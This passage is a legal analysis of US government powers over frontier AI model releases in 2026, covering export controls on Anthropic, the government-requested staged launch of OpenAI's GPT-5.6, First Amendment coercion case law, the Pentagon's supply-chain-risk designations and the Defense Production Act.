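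The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The D.C. Circuit applied this to a national security decision in Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (2014). Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace the Navy used for training. It notified the committee only after the purchase. President Barack Obama then ordered Ralls to sell, and the governing statute barred courts from reviewing his decision.

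The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. Before taking its property, the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Classified evidence could stay secret. The court rejected the government's argument that Ralls gave up this protection by skipping the voluntary review before the purchase. A developer that launched without submitting its model to the government could make the same argument Ralls did.

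Anthropic would have had a plausible claim under *Ralls* because Lutnick's letter did not give the facts behind the order. Amazon had already given Anthropic its report, but Anthropic had no comparable account of the government's tests or of the government's reasons for fearing diversion to foreign spies.

The government would have had two good answers. First, courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, so Anthropic would have needed to point to other property, such as its contracts with American customers. Second, officials may act first in an emergency and hear the company afterwards. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials three days after the letter, but a meeting gives a company less chance to respond if it still doesn't know what evidence it has to answer.

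Legion would have had a weaker claim. In O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center (1980), the government cut off funding to a nursing home, and the residents demanded a hearing because they would have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Customers of a suspended AI model are in much the same position.

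Even a developer that won in court would gain only a better procedure. The court in Ralls did not return the company's wind farms. BIS could disclose its unclassified evidence, read the developer's reply and issue the same order again.

Anthropic could also have claimed that officials violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public stand on military uses of AI. Rozenshtein noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order and linked it to the Pentagon's break with the company. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This is some evidence of a retaliatory motive, but Lutnick signed the order, not Hegseth, and Amazon's warning gave officials another reason to act.

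### Who can sue

A federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means the plaintiff has suffered a real injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. Anthropic would have met this test easily because the order named the company and caused it to lose customers.

A customer suing the government has to explain why the government caused its injury when the developer cut off access. Legion argued in its complaint that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". The Supreme Court has made such arguments easier to win. In Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA (2025), it let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that applied only to carmakers, because fewer petrol cars would predictably reduce fuel sales.

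Legion's position was at least as good. The letter itself barred Anthropic from serving the Canadian developers. The loss of access for Legion's American staff was also predictable, since Lutnick reportedly told Amodei that the goal was to take the models down. A ruling would probably have helped too, because Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the day after the controls ended.

Legion may not have had standing for both models. The complaint, as MLex quotes it, claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, the public model. Unless Legion was one of the partners selected for Mythos 5, it had no access to that model to lose, and a court could have limited the case to Fable 5.

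### Whether withdrawing the order ends the case

A lawsuit can also proceed only while the court can still give the plaintiff some relief. Once Lutnick had lifted the controls, an order setting them aside would have changed nothing for Legion, so the government could have asked the court to dismiss the case as moot.

The main exception is voluntary cessation, which stops a defendant from escaping a lawsuit by halting the disputed conduct and then starting again. The Supreme Court applied it to a security programme in FBI v. Fikre (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, learned while travelling abroad that the government had put him on the No Fly List, which bars people from commercial flights. He said FBI agents offered to take him off the list if he became an informant. After he sued, the government removed him and declared it would not put him back based on the information it then had.

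The Court held unanimously that this did not end the case. The government must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to repeat the conduct, but its declaration left it free to list Fikre again if he did the same things again.

Lutnick gave less assurance than that, since he had reserved the right to restore the controls. Under Fikre, Legion would therefore have had a serious argument for continuing its lawsuit.

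The government could have answered that it lifted the controls because Anthropic had improved its safeguards, not because Legion had sued. The D.C. Circuit has sometimes been less suspicious when an agency changed course for reasons unrelated to the litigation. A new order would probably involve a different jailbreak or a newer model, so the government could also call it a separate dispute.

Courts will sometimes decide a moot case if the same problem is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a lawsuit to finish. Nineteen days is certainly too short. But the plaintiff must show that the problem is likely to affect it again, and an order against another developer whose models Legion did not use would not meet that requirement.

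A claim for money would have kept the case from becoming moot, since lifting the controls did not repay anyone's losses. But customers are unlikely to win compensation. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the war, which left the Omnia Commercial Company without the cheap steel it had contracted to buy. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel, not Omnia's contract.

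### What it costs to defy an order

A developer could also simply keep its model online and argue in its defence that the order was unlawful. The U.S. Code makes this extremely risky:

| Penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine for a willful violation | $1 million |
| Prison for an individual | 20 years |
| Civil fine for each violation | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

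The Commerce Department raises the $300,000 figure to account for inflation. Under the U.S. Code, the department can also revoke a violator's export licences and ban it from exporting.

Civil fines apply to each violation. If a developer kept serving 10,000 foreign customers and the department counted each customer as one violation, the maximum fine would be at least $3 billion. The department could try to count every session instead. A company that had received a letter addressed to it could hardly claim not to know about the requirement, and its executives would risk prison on a disputed point of law.

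ECRA restores some protection at this stage because its exemption from the APA does not cover civil penalties. The department can impose those only after notice and the chance of a formal hearing. But the company would get that hearing only after it had taken the risk.

Business Law Today (2026) cited the penalties as one reason Anthropic disabled both models. Anthropic could have obeyed the order and sued at the same time, since courts do not require companies to break a law before challenging it. The company was already fighting the Pentagon's designation in two courts. When reporters asked about Legion's suit, Anthropic pointed to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership".

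The difference probably lay in what a lawsuit could achieve. Anthropic could ask judges to examine the government's evidence in a suit against the Pentagon. A suit against the Commerce Department would have rested on one claim that was very unlikely to succeed and a due process claim that might only have produced a better-explained order. Both sides also wanted a quick settlement, as Rozenshtein observed at the time, because a long ban would have driven customers away from Anthropic and weakened confidence in American AI companies generally.

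The chip maker Nvidia had made a similar choice in April 2025, after BIS required a licence for sales of its H20 chip to China. The company warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion, but it lobbied for permission to resume sales and did not sue.

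## GPT-5.6 and restrictions made by request

Within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model without issuing an order. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, it gave the model to about 20 companies and opened it to the public on July 9. No official is known to have cited a statute or sent OpenAI a letter like Lutnick's. When a developer agrees to a request, officials can get much of what an order would give them, and a court has very little to review.

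### How OpenAI came to limit the launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request to limit the release came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advise the President but do not license companies. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Altman on June 24 and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

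OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that the company was starting with a limited preview at the government's "request", for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) went further, reporting that the government had approved each company. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan, for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

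These accounts could all describe the same process, since feedback is effectively a veto if the company drops every name that officials question. The index from Protect Democracy's lawsuit supports the stronger version, because the earliest message about "cleared" partners is dated the day before the preview began.

Altman called the limited preview "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, and wrote that it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected officials to approve customers one by one. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer networks.

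OpenAI's own tests placed GPT-5.6 below the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on when a dangerous ability calls for stronger safeguards. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI still cited the limits of such tests and the model's large jump in ability as reasons for a phased release. The company therefore had its own safety argument for limiting the initial release, although Altman's post shows that it had intended a broad one.

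CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman said that Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were involved, according to Quartz (2026). He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that he also told CNBC OpenAI had made "many changes". Neither side appears to have published a list of the changes, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer they made the model.

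On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad launch, and the company announced late that night that it would launch two days later. A White House official disputed this, telling Mitchell that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

That is legally correct, since OpenAI would have broken no known rule by launching on June 26 as planned. But it is hard to reconcile with what happened, since Lutnick wanted approval across the government and there was a list of cleared customers.

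### Mythos Preview and the choice of early users

Anthropic had faced a similar dispute in the spring, when the White House opposed its plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and worried that serving about 120 organisations in total would slow the model for government users, including the NSA.

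The security worry had some basis, since members of a private online forum gained access to the model without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. The worry about computing power was different because the government was acting as a customer that wanted to protect its own supply. Anthropic rejected that worry outright. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

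According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company spent several weeks working with the government and others before announcing about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries on June 2. That was twice as many as in the plan officials had opposed, so the White House had delayed the expansion but had not kept it small.

The two sides also fell out over particular names, which led to the disputed threat of export controls.

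By July, officials seemed to want to choose early users themselves. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had picked their own, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. Two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who got access, in a report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One person said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts. Another said that GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. A White House official again replied that the administration does not approve releases.

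The index from the lawsuit supports part of CNBC's report. The messages about cleared partners continue until September 17, well after the voluntary framework was finished. But they don't show what would happen to a developer that gave its model to a company the government had not cleared.

### Launches since August

OpenAI and Google launched their next models in different ways:

| Model | First users | Wider access | Government's known part |
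|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, September 3 | Paying users and developers within days | Reviewed the model before launch |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cybersecurity partners, September 30 | Paying developers and top-tier subscribers next | No request known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying users and developers, November 17 | The same day | No request known |

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for its own reasons. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that this was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level for hacking, and that it had held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company's account does not mention a government request.

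Officials reviewed Astra. Altman called the review "productive" and stressed to a reporter that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). That remark could mean that OpenAI values the review or that it sees no real choice. OpenAI gave the model first to organisations in the Daybreak programme and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days" (Axios, *Welcome to the AGI era*, 2026).

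Google also started with a small group, giving cybersecurity partners Gemini 4 Argon first (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala) reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were next, but that Google had not set a date for general launch. Google also has its own trusted-access programme, Fairwind (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*). A staged launch is therefore weak evidence of government control, because developers have their own commercial and safety reasons to stage launches.

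GPT-6.2 Astra had no such first stage. OpenAI released it to paying ChatGPT users and developers on the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If officials had a rule in June that every model as capable as Mythos must start with a list of cleared customers, they seem to have dropped it by November. Alternatively, they may have finished reviewing GPT-6.2 in private before the launch. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

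### When a request becomes unlawful

Officials may ask a company to do something and argue hard for it, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to make the company suppress speech. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in Bantam Books v. Sullivan.

Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone. Instead, it sent a distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable. It thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what he had done about the listed books. The distributor stopped selling them, and four publishers sued. The Court ruled for the publishers, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution from public officers.

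Two parts of that decision matter for AI. The commission lost even though it had no power to punish anyone, so a White House office cannot defend itself just by saying it is not a regulator. The decision also let the publishers sue even though the notices had gone to someone else.

The Court returned to the subject in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The NRA, the country's main gun rights group, alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these claims, if true, described unlawful coercion. A judge has to ask whether an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court found four factors helpful:

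- the official's wording and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the company;
- whether the company took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

No single factor decides the case.

A court can also find that the government coerced a company when the company denies it. In Backpage v. Dart (2015), a county sheriff had sent letters urging Visa and Mastercard to stop handling payments for a website with adult advertisements, and both companies stopped. Visa told the federal appeals court in Chicago that it had not felt threatened, but Judge Richard Posner doubted that an executive would ever admit to being afraid of a sheriff, and the court ordered the sheriff to stop pressuring the companies. A court could be just as sceptical of OpenAI's claim that its decision was voluntary.

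Someone who sues over government pressure has to prove that the pressure caused the harm. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before officials got involved, and the plaintiffs could not link particular removals to particular officials. They also failed to show that they were likely to be harmed in the same way again.

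These cases all concern speech, so they help an AI developer only to the extent that offering a model, or what the model writes, is protected speech. The courts have not settled that question. Officials would also point out that they were worried about hacking, whereas Vullo was accused of punishing a group for its political views.

### Whether OpenAI was coerced

The known evidence on wording and tone favours the government. Nobody has published the request, but OpenAI described its relations with officials as ongoing engagement, and Altman called the officials' technical abilities impressive.

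Lutnick's regulatory power over OpenAI supports the opposite conclusion, although the two White House offices that made the request have no such power. He had signed the letter to Anthropic twelve days before he discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman. Doubts about whether export law covers a hosted model would not have reassured OpenAI much, since Anthropic had shut its models down anyway.

In its statement, OpenAI accepted the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it believed that refusing would have made a broad launch slower or less certain. The Center for American Progress is sure that OpenAI was thinking of what had happened to Anthropic. That is likely, but it remains an inference. OpenAI had begun working with officials on the launch before June 12, so the order cannot explain all of its cooperation.

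No public evidence shows that anyone mentioned consequences to OpenAI before June 26. The plainest statements about them came later. Kessler spoke to Congress of the "tools at our disposal" five days after the public launch, S&P Global reported.

In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further in an interview with The Information. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were and added that the government had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, where he is responsible for relations with the developers (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

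Michael said that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model. Axios' timeline shows a longer interval, so he may have been counting from a later refusal. The exact interval hardly matters to a developer deciding how to answer the next request.

These remarks cannot have influenced OpenAI in June. They are some evidence of how officials regarded the order against Anthropic, and they would be much stronger evidence in a dispute over a later request, because the developer could show a court that the head of BIS had tied export controls to a supposedly voluntary process. Based on the public evidence, a claim that officials coerced OpenAI over GPT-5.6 would probably fail, unless the private messages contain a threat.

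### Why a lawsuit is unlikely

OpenAI had little reason to sue. The preview lasted 13 days, far less time than a court would have needed, and a lawsuit would have damaged relations with the people reviewing the model. Altman also confirmed to CNBC in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company, according to Quartz.

If OpenAI had sued, the APA would not have helped much, because a request has no legal consequences on its face and would probably fail the test in Bennett v. Spear. The D.C. Circuit took a strict view of that test in National Mining Association v. McCarthy (2014). The Environmental Protection Agency had issued guidance urging tougher permit conditions for coal mines. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, accepted that companies might feel pressure to comply but held that they could not challenge the guidance because they could legally ignore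 it. Government lawyers could make the same argument about GPT-5.6 by citing the White House statement that no permission is "required or granted."

A First Amendment claim avoids that problem, because a plaintiff can ask a court directly for an order against officials who are violating the Constitution. But such an order only prevents future harm. Compensation is not a realistic alternative, because the Supreme Court held in Egbert v. Boule (2022) that people cannot sue federal officials for damages over First Amendment retaliation.

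A customer left out of the preview would find causation easier to prove than the plaintiffs in Murthy did, because OpenAI announced that it was limiting access at the government's request and Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The government would answer that OpenAI had also given safety reasons for a phased release. Either way, the customer would run out of time. Legion LegalTech took 11 days to file its complaint about Fable 5, and a customer that sued as quickly over GPT-5.6 would have had two days left before the model became available to everyone.

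### Licensing or cooperation

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, saw the GPT-5.6 preview as proof that the voluntary programme was really compulsory. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the preview began, he argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, described to Fortune "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers.

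The Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion because officials set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early and when the public may have it. The think tank worries most about favouritism. An administration could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold it from the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's in which the President's family had invested. The think tank presents both cases as hypothetical. But no published rule would prevent them, and a customer might never learn that officials had denied it access.

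The case for calling this cooperation starts with the risk. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws could do serious damage within days of launch, and Congress is slow. Altman told Axios that he had expected lawmakers to set up a basic framework after he testified in 2023, but they still had not. Officials dealt with GPT-5.6 in a few weeks. OpenAI fixed problems reviewers had found, and the public got the model less than two weeks late. Altman also saw a benefit for the company, since a developer that wants to offer a powerful model widely needs people to trust its safety claims. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that a government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, subject to court review.

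Holding back an American model gives defenders extra time only until foreign competitors catch up. On July 17, eight days after GPT-5.6 became public, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as largely level with GPT-5.6 and Fable. David Sacks, who had defended the controls on Anthropic a month earlier, responded that America would lose the AI race if it "bogged" itself down with rules that other countries ignored.

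"De facto licensing" describes the practice in June and July well. OpenAI wanted an open launch, gave it up when officials asked, and waited until they were satisfied. The term makes the process sound fairer than it was in one respect, because a company that applies for a real licence can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. The term fits the autumn less well, because OpenAI chose to delay GPT-6 Astra itself, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached paying customers in one day.

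A licence differs from a request in what happens to a company that refuses, and there is only one clear example of a refusal. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 on June 12 and was under export controls by that evening. No developer is known to have launched a model over the government's objection since then. If one did, officials would have to either allow the launch or defend their legal powers publicly.

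## Other federal powers, from procurement bans to the Defense Production Act

Emil Michael said in October that the government had many tools besides export controls. He had helped to use one of them in March, when he wrote the memorandum behind the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic as a supplier. Officials could also try to halt a launch under the Defense Production Act or the President's emergency economic powers. Congress wrote these laws for other purposes, and none of them clearly covers a model that an American company offers to the American public.

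### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its limits on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

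On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, and the administration responded the next day with three measures:

- President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
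- Hegseth told military contractors, suppliers and partners to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- Hegseth also told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it formally did on March 3.

Hegseth's order to contractors could have affected the public most. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold military contracts and sell access to Claude. If they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic would have lost much of its computing power and many of its customers, and might have struggled to launch anything. But the government later conceded in court that no statute authorised the order.

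The formal designation was narrower. Hegseth issued it under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on March 9. Both cases are called Anthropic v. Department of War, the name the Defense Department now uses for itself.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of enactment | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
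| Who can use the power | The Defense Secretary | The head of any executive agency |
| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

Under either statute, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its sensitive information systems and tell its contractors not to use that supplier's products in their work on those systems. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic as arguing that a section 3252 designation "cannot affect how contractors use Claude to serve other customers". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, agreed, and added that the statute does not let the Defense Secretary keep a company from supplying other federal agencies.

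### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to change suppliers by ordinary means. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on nearly every claim.

Lin held first that Anthropic did not fit the statutory definition. Section 3252 is aimed at adversaries that might "sabotage" a national security system, build harmful functions into it or otherwise undermine it. She read this as covering hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms.

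The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic would have to train a replacement to change the model's behaviour, and the Pentagon would test the replacement before using it.

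The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware. But that difficulty applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'.

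Hegseth also skipped required steps. Before excluding a supplier, he had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He stated that none were reasonably available but did not discuss any. The Pentagon's own rules called for its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

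Lin concluded that the security reasons were a pretext. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis supporting the designation, was dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "I think we are very close here." Lin held that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had violated due process by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand.

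Anthropic lost its ultra vires claim that Trump had no power to order all agencies to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had not shown he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A developer fighting an export order would have to rely heavily on this kind of claim, so Anthropic's success against Hegseth is a poor guide to how it would have done against Lutnick's letter.

A procurement order can also be hard to challenge in court. When the Pentagon limits disclosure of its reasons, section 3252 bars federal courts from reviewing its action. An article in Lawfare argued that the bar may protect only the decision to keep the reasons secret, and that Anthropic had several ways around it anyway. The bar mattered less in Anthropic's case because the government had filed its whole record publicly.

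### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case, but the court refused on April 8. The judges weighed the company's "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against interfering with military procurement during an armed conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

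The court then rejected the challenge by 2 to 1 on September 25. According to the fullest available account, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the outcome depended largely on the wider definition in the 2018 statute, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the definition can apply even if the supplier has no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

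Anthropic had presented evidence that it has no remote off switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. Both points are true, but every developer shapes its models through training, so on this reading the Pentagon could probably exclude any AI supplier that insists on limits the Pentagon dislikes.

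Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought it covered only deliberate, deceptive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling for contractors generally.

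The two courts can reach different conclusions about the designations without contradicting each other, because the statutes define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Yet Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin gave that passage great weight, and the memorandum is difficult to read as concerned only with the contract.

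On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

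In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The section 4713 designation remains in force for now, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### What a buyer can do to a public launch

Anthropic kept selling Claude to the public throughout the dispute. It announced Mythos Preview in April and launched Fable 5 in June without needing the Pentagon's permission for either. The White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos that spring, while the government was defending the designation in court.

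The administration's measures were still a serious threat to the company. Anthropic estimated that the full set would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the government's actions. A developer that depends on government work might delay a launch to avoid similar measures, while one that sells mostly to consumers could accept the loss and go ahead.

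The government could also use a contract more directly by requiring a supplier to get approval before launching any new model. The D.C. Circuit's decision gives this idea some support, because the court allowed the Pentagon to exclude a company for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential. A developer could avoid the requirement by declining the contract, but if the Pentagon then designated the developer a supply chain risk, it would lose its work as a subcontractor too.

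The Constitution may limit a Pentagon contract term that bars a developer from launching a model publicly. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of receiving funding to fight AIDS. The government may set conditions on the work it pays for, but it may not use them to control what the recipient says elsewhere. A ban on public launches would also apply outside the developer's work for the Pentagon, but the ruling helps the developer only if a launch counts as speech.

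### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, to help the military get supplies ahead of civilian customers. The original act included a power to requisition property, and it was one of the laws that Truman bypassed when he seized the steel mills. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Three of the remaining powers could apply to an AI developer, whether or not it already does business with the government:

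1. **Priority orders.** The President can require a company to fill an order for national defence before its other orders.
2. **Allocation.** The President can direct how companies distribute "materials, services, and facilities".
3. **Information gathering.** The President can demand records and reports needed to carry out the act.

These powers are temporary. A 2018 law renewed them until September 30, 2025, and they now depend on further extensions by Congress. Hegseth evidently considered the act usable in February 2026, when he threatened to use it against Anthropic. A developer that received an order would first need to check that an extension was in effect when the government issued the order. Some other parts of the act, including the provisions on reviewing foreign investments, are permanent.

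A priority order forces a company to supply something, so it is badly suited to stopping a launch, though it could delay one indirectly. If the NSA ordered most of the computing capacity a developer had set aside for a new model, the developer might have too little left to serve the public. But the government would have to pay for that capacity and show a defence need for it, and the developer could still launch with whatever capacity remained or rent more.

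Hegseth's threat was of this kind, since he wanted more access to Claude. Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence. The regulations on priority orders let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and Anthropic could have argued that its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were part of those terms. The Pentagon would have replied that the phrase covers commercial matters such as price and delivery, and that a supplier should not be able to get around a defence law by writing its own exceptions.

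Hegseth never carried out the threat, but it helped Anthropic in court. An order under the act would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Lin thought it implausible that Hegseth sincerely regarded the company as a saboteur within days of threatening such an order.

The allocation power is closer to a power to halt a launch. Commerce Department regulations allow an allocation directive requiring a company to stop or reduce production of an item. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to restrict exports of masks and medical gloves so that American hospitals could have them.

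Masks were scarce, but an official who tried to allocate a model would have difficulty showing that it was scarce too. Section 101(b) of the act bars the government from using these powers to control general distribution in the civilian market unless the President finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs without significantly disrupting the market. A model does not run out when more people use it, and officials who want to halt a launch usually worry that too many people will have the model, not that the military will have too little of it.

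If AI chips ran short during a war, the President might order data centres to give up civilian work, including a planned model launch, to meet military needs. The order would depend on how many chips the military needed, regardless of how dangerous the model was, and the developer could launch as soon as it found other chips.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level above almost every model of the time. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the executive order on his first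 day back in office in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

Critics argued that Biden had stretched the power, since Congress meant it for studying whether industry could meet defence needs. The Commerce Department replied that it needed the reports for that purpose, because the military would depend on advanced AI. Even on the department's reading, a company that filed its report could launch the next day. Officials who learned from a mandatory report that a model was dangerous would need another law to stop its release.

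The act therefore gives the government no power to forbid a launch because a model is unsafe. Its penalties are also much lighter than those under export law. A person who willfully disobeys a priority or allocation order faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

### Emergency economic powers

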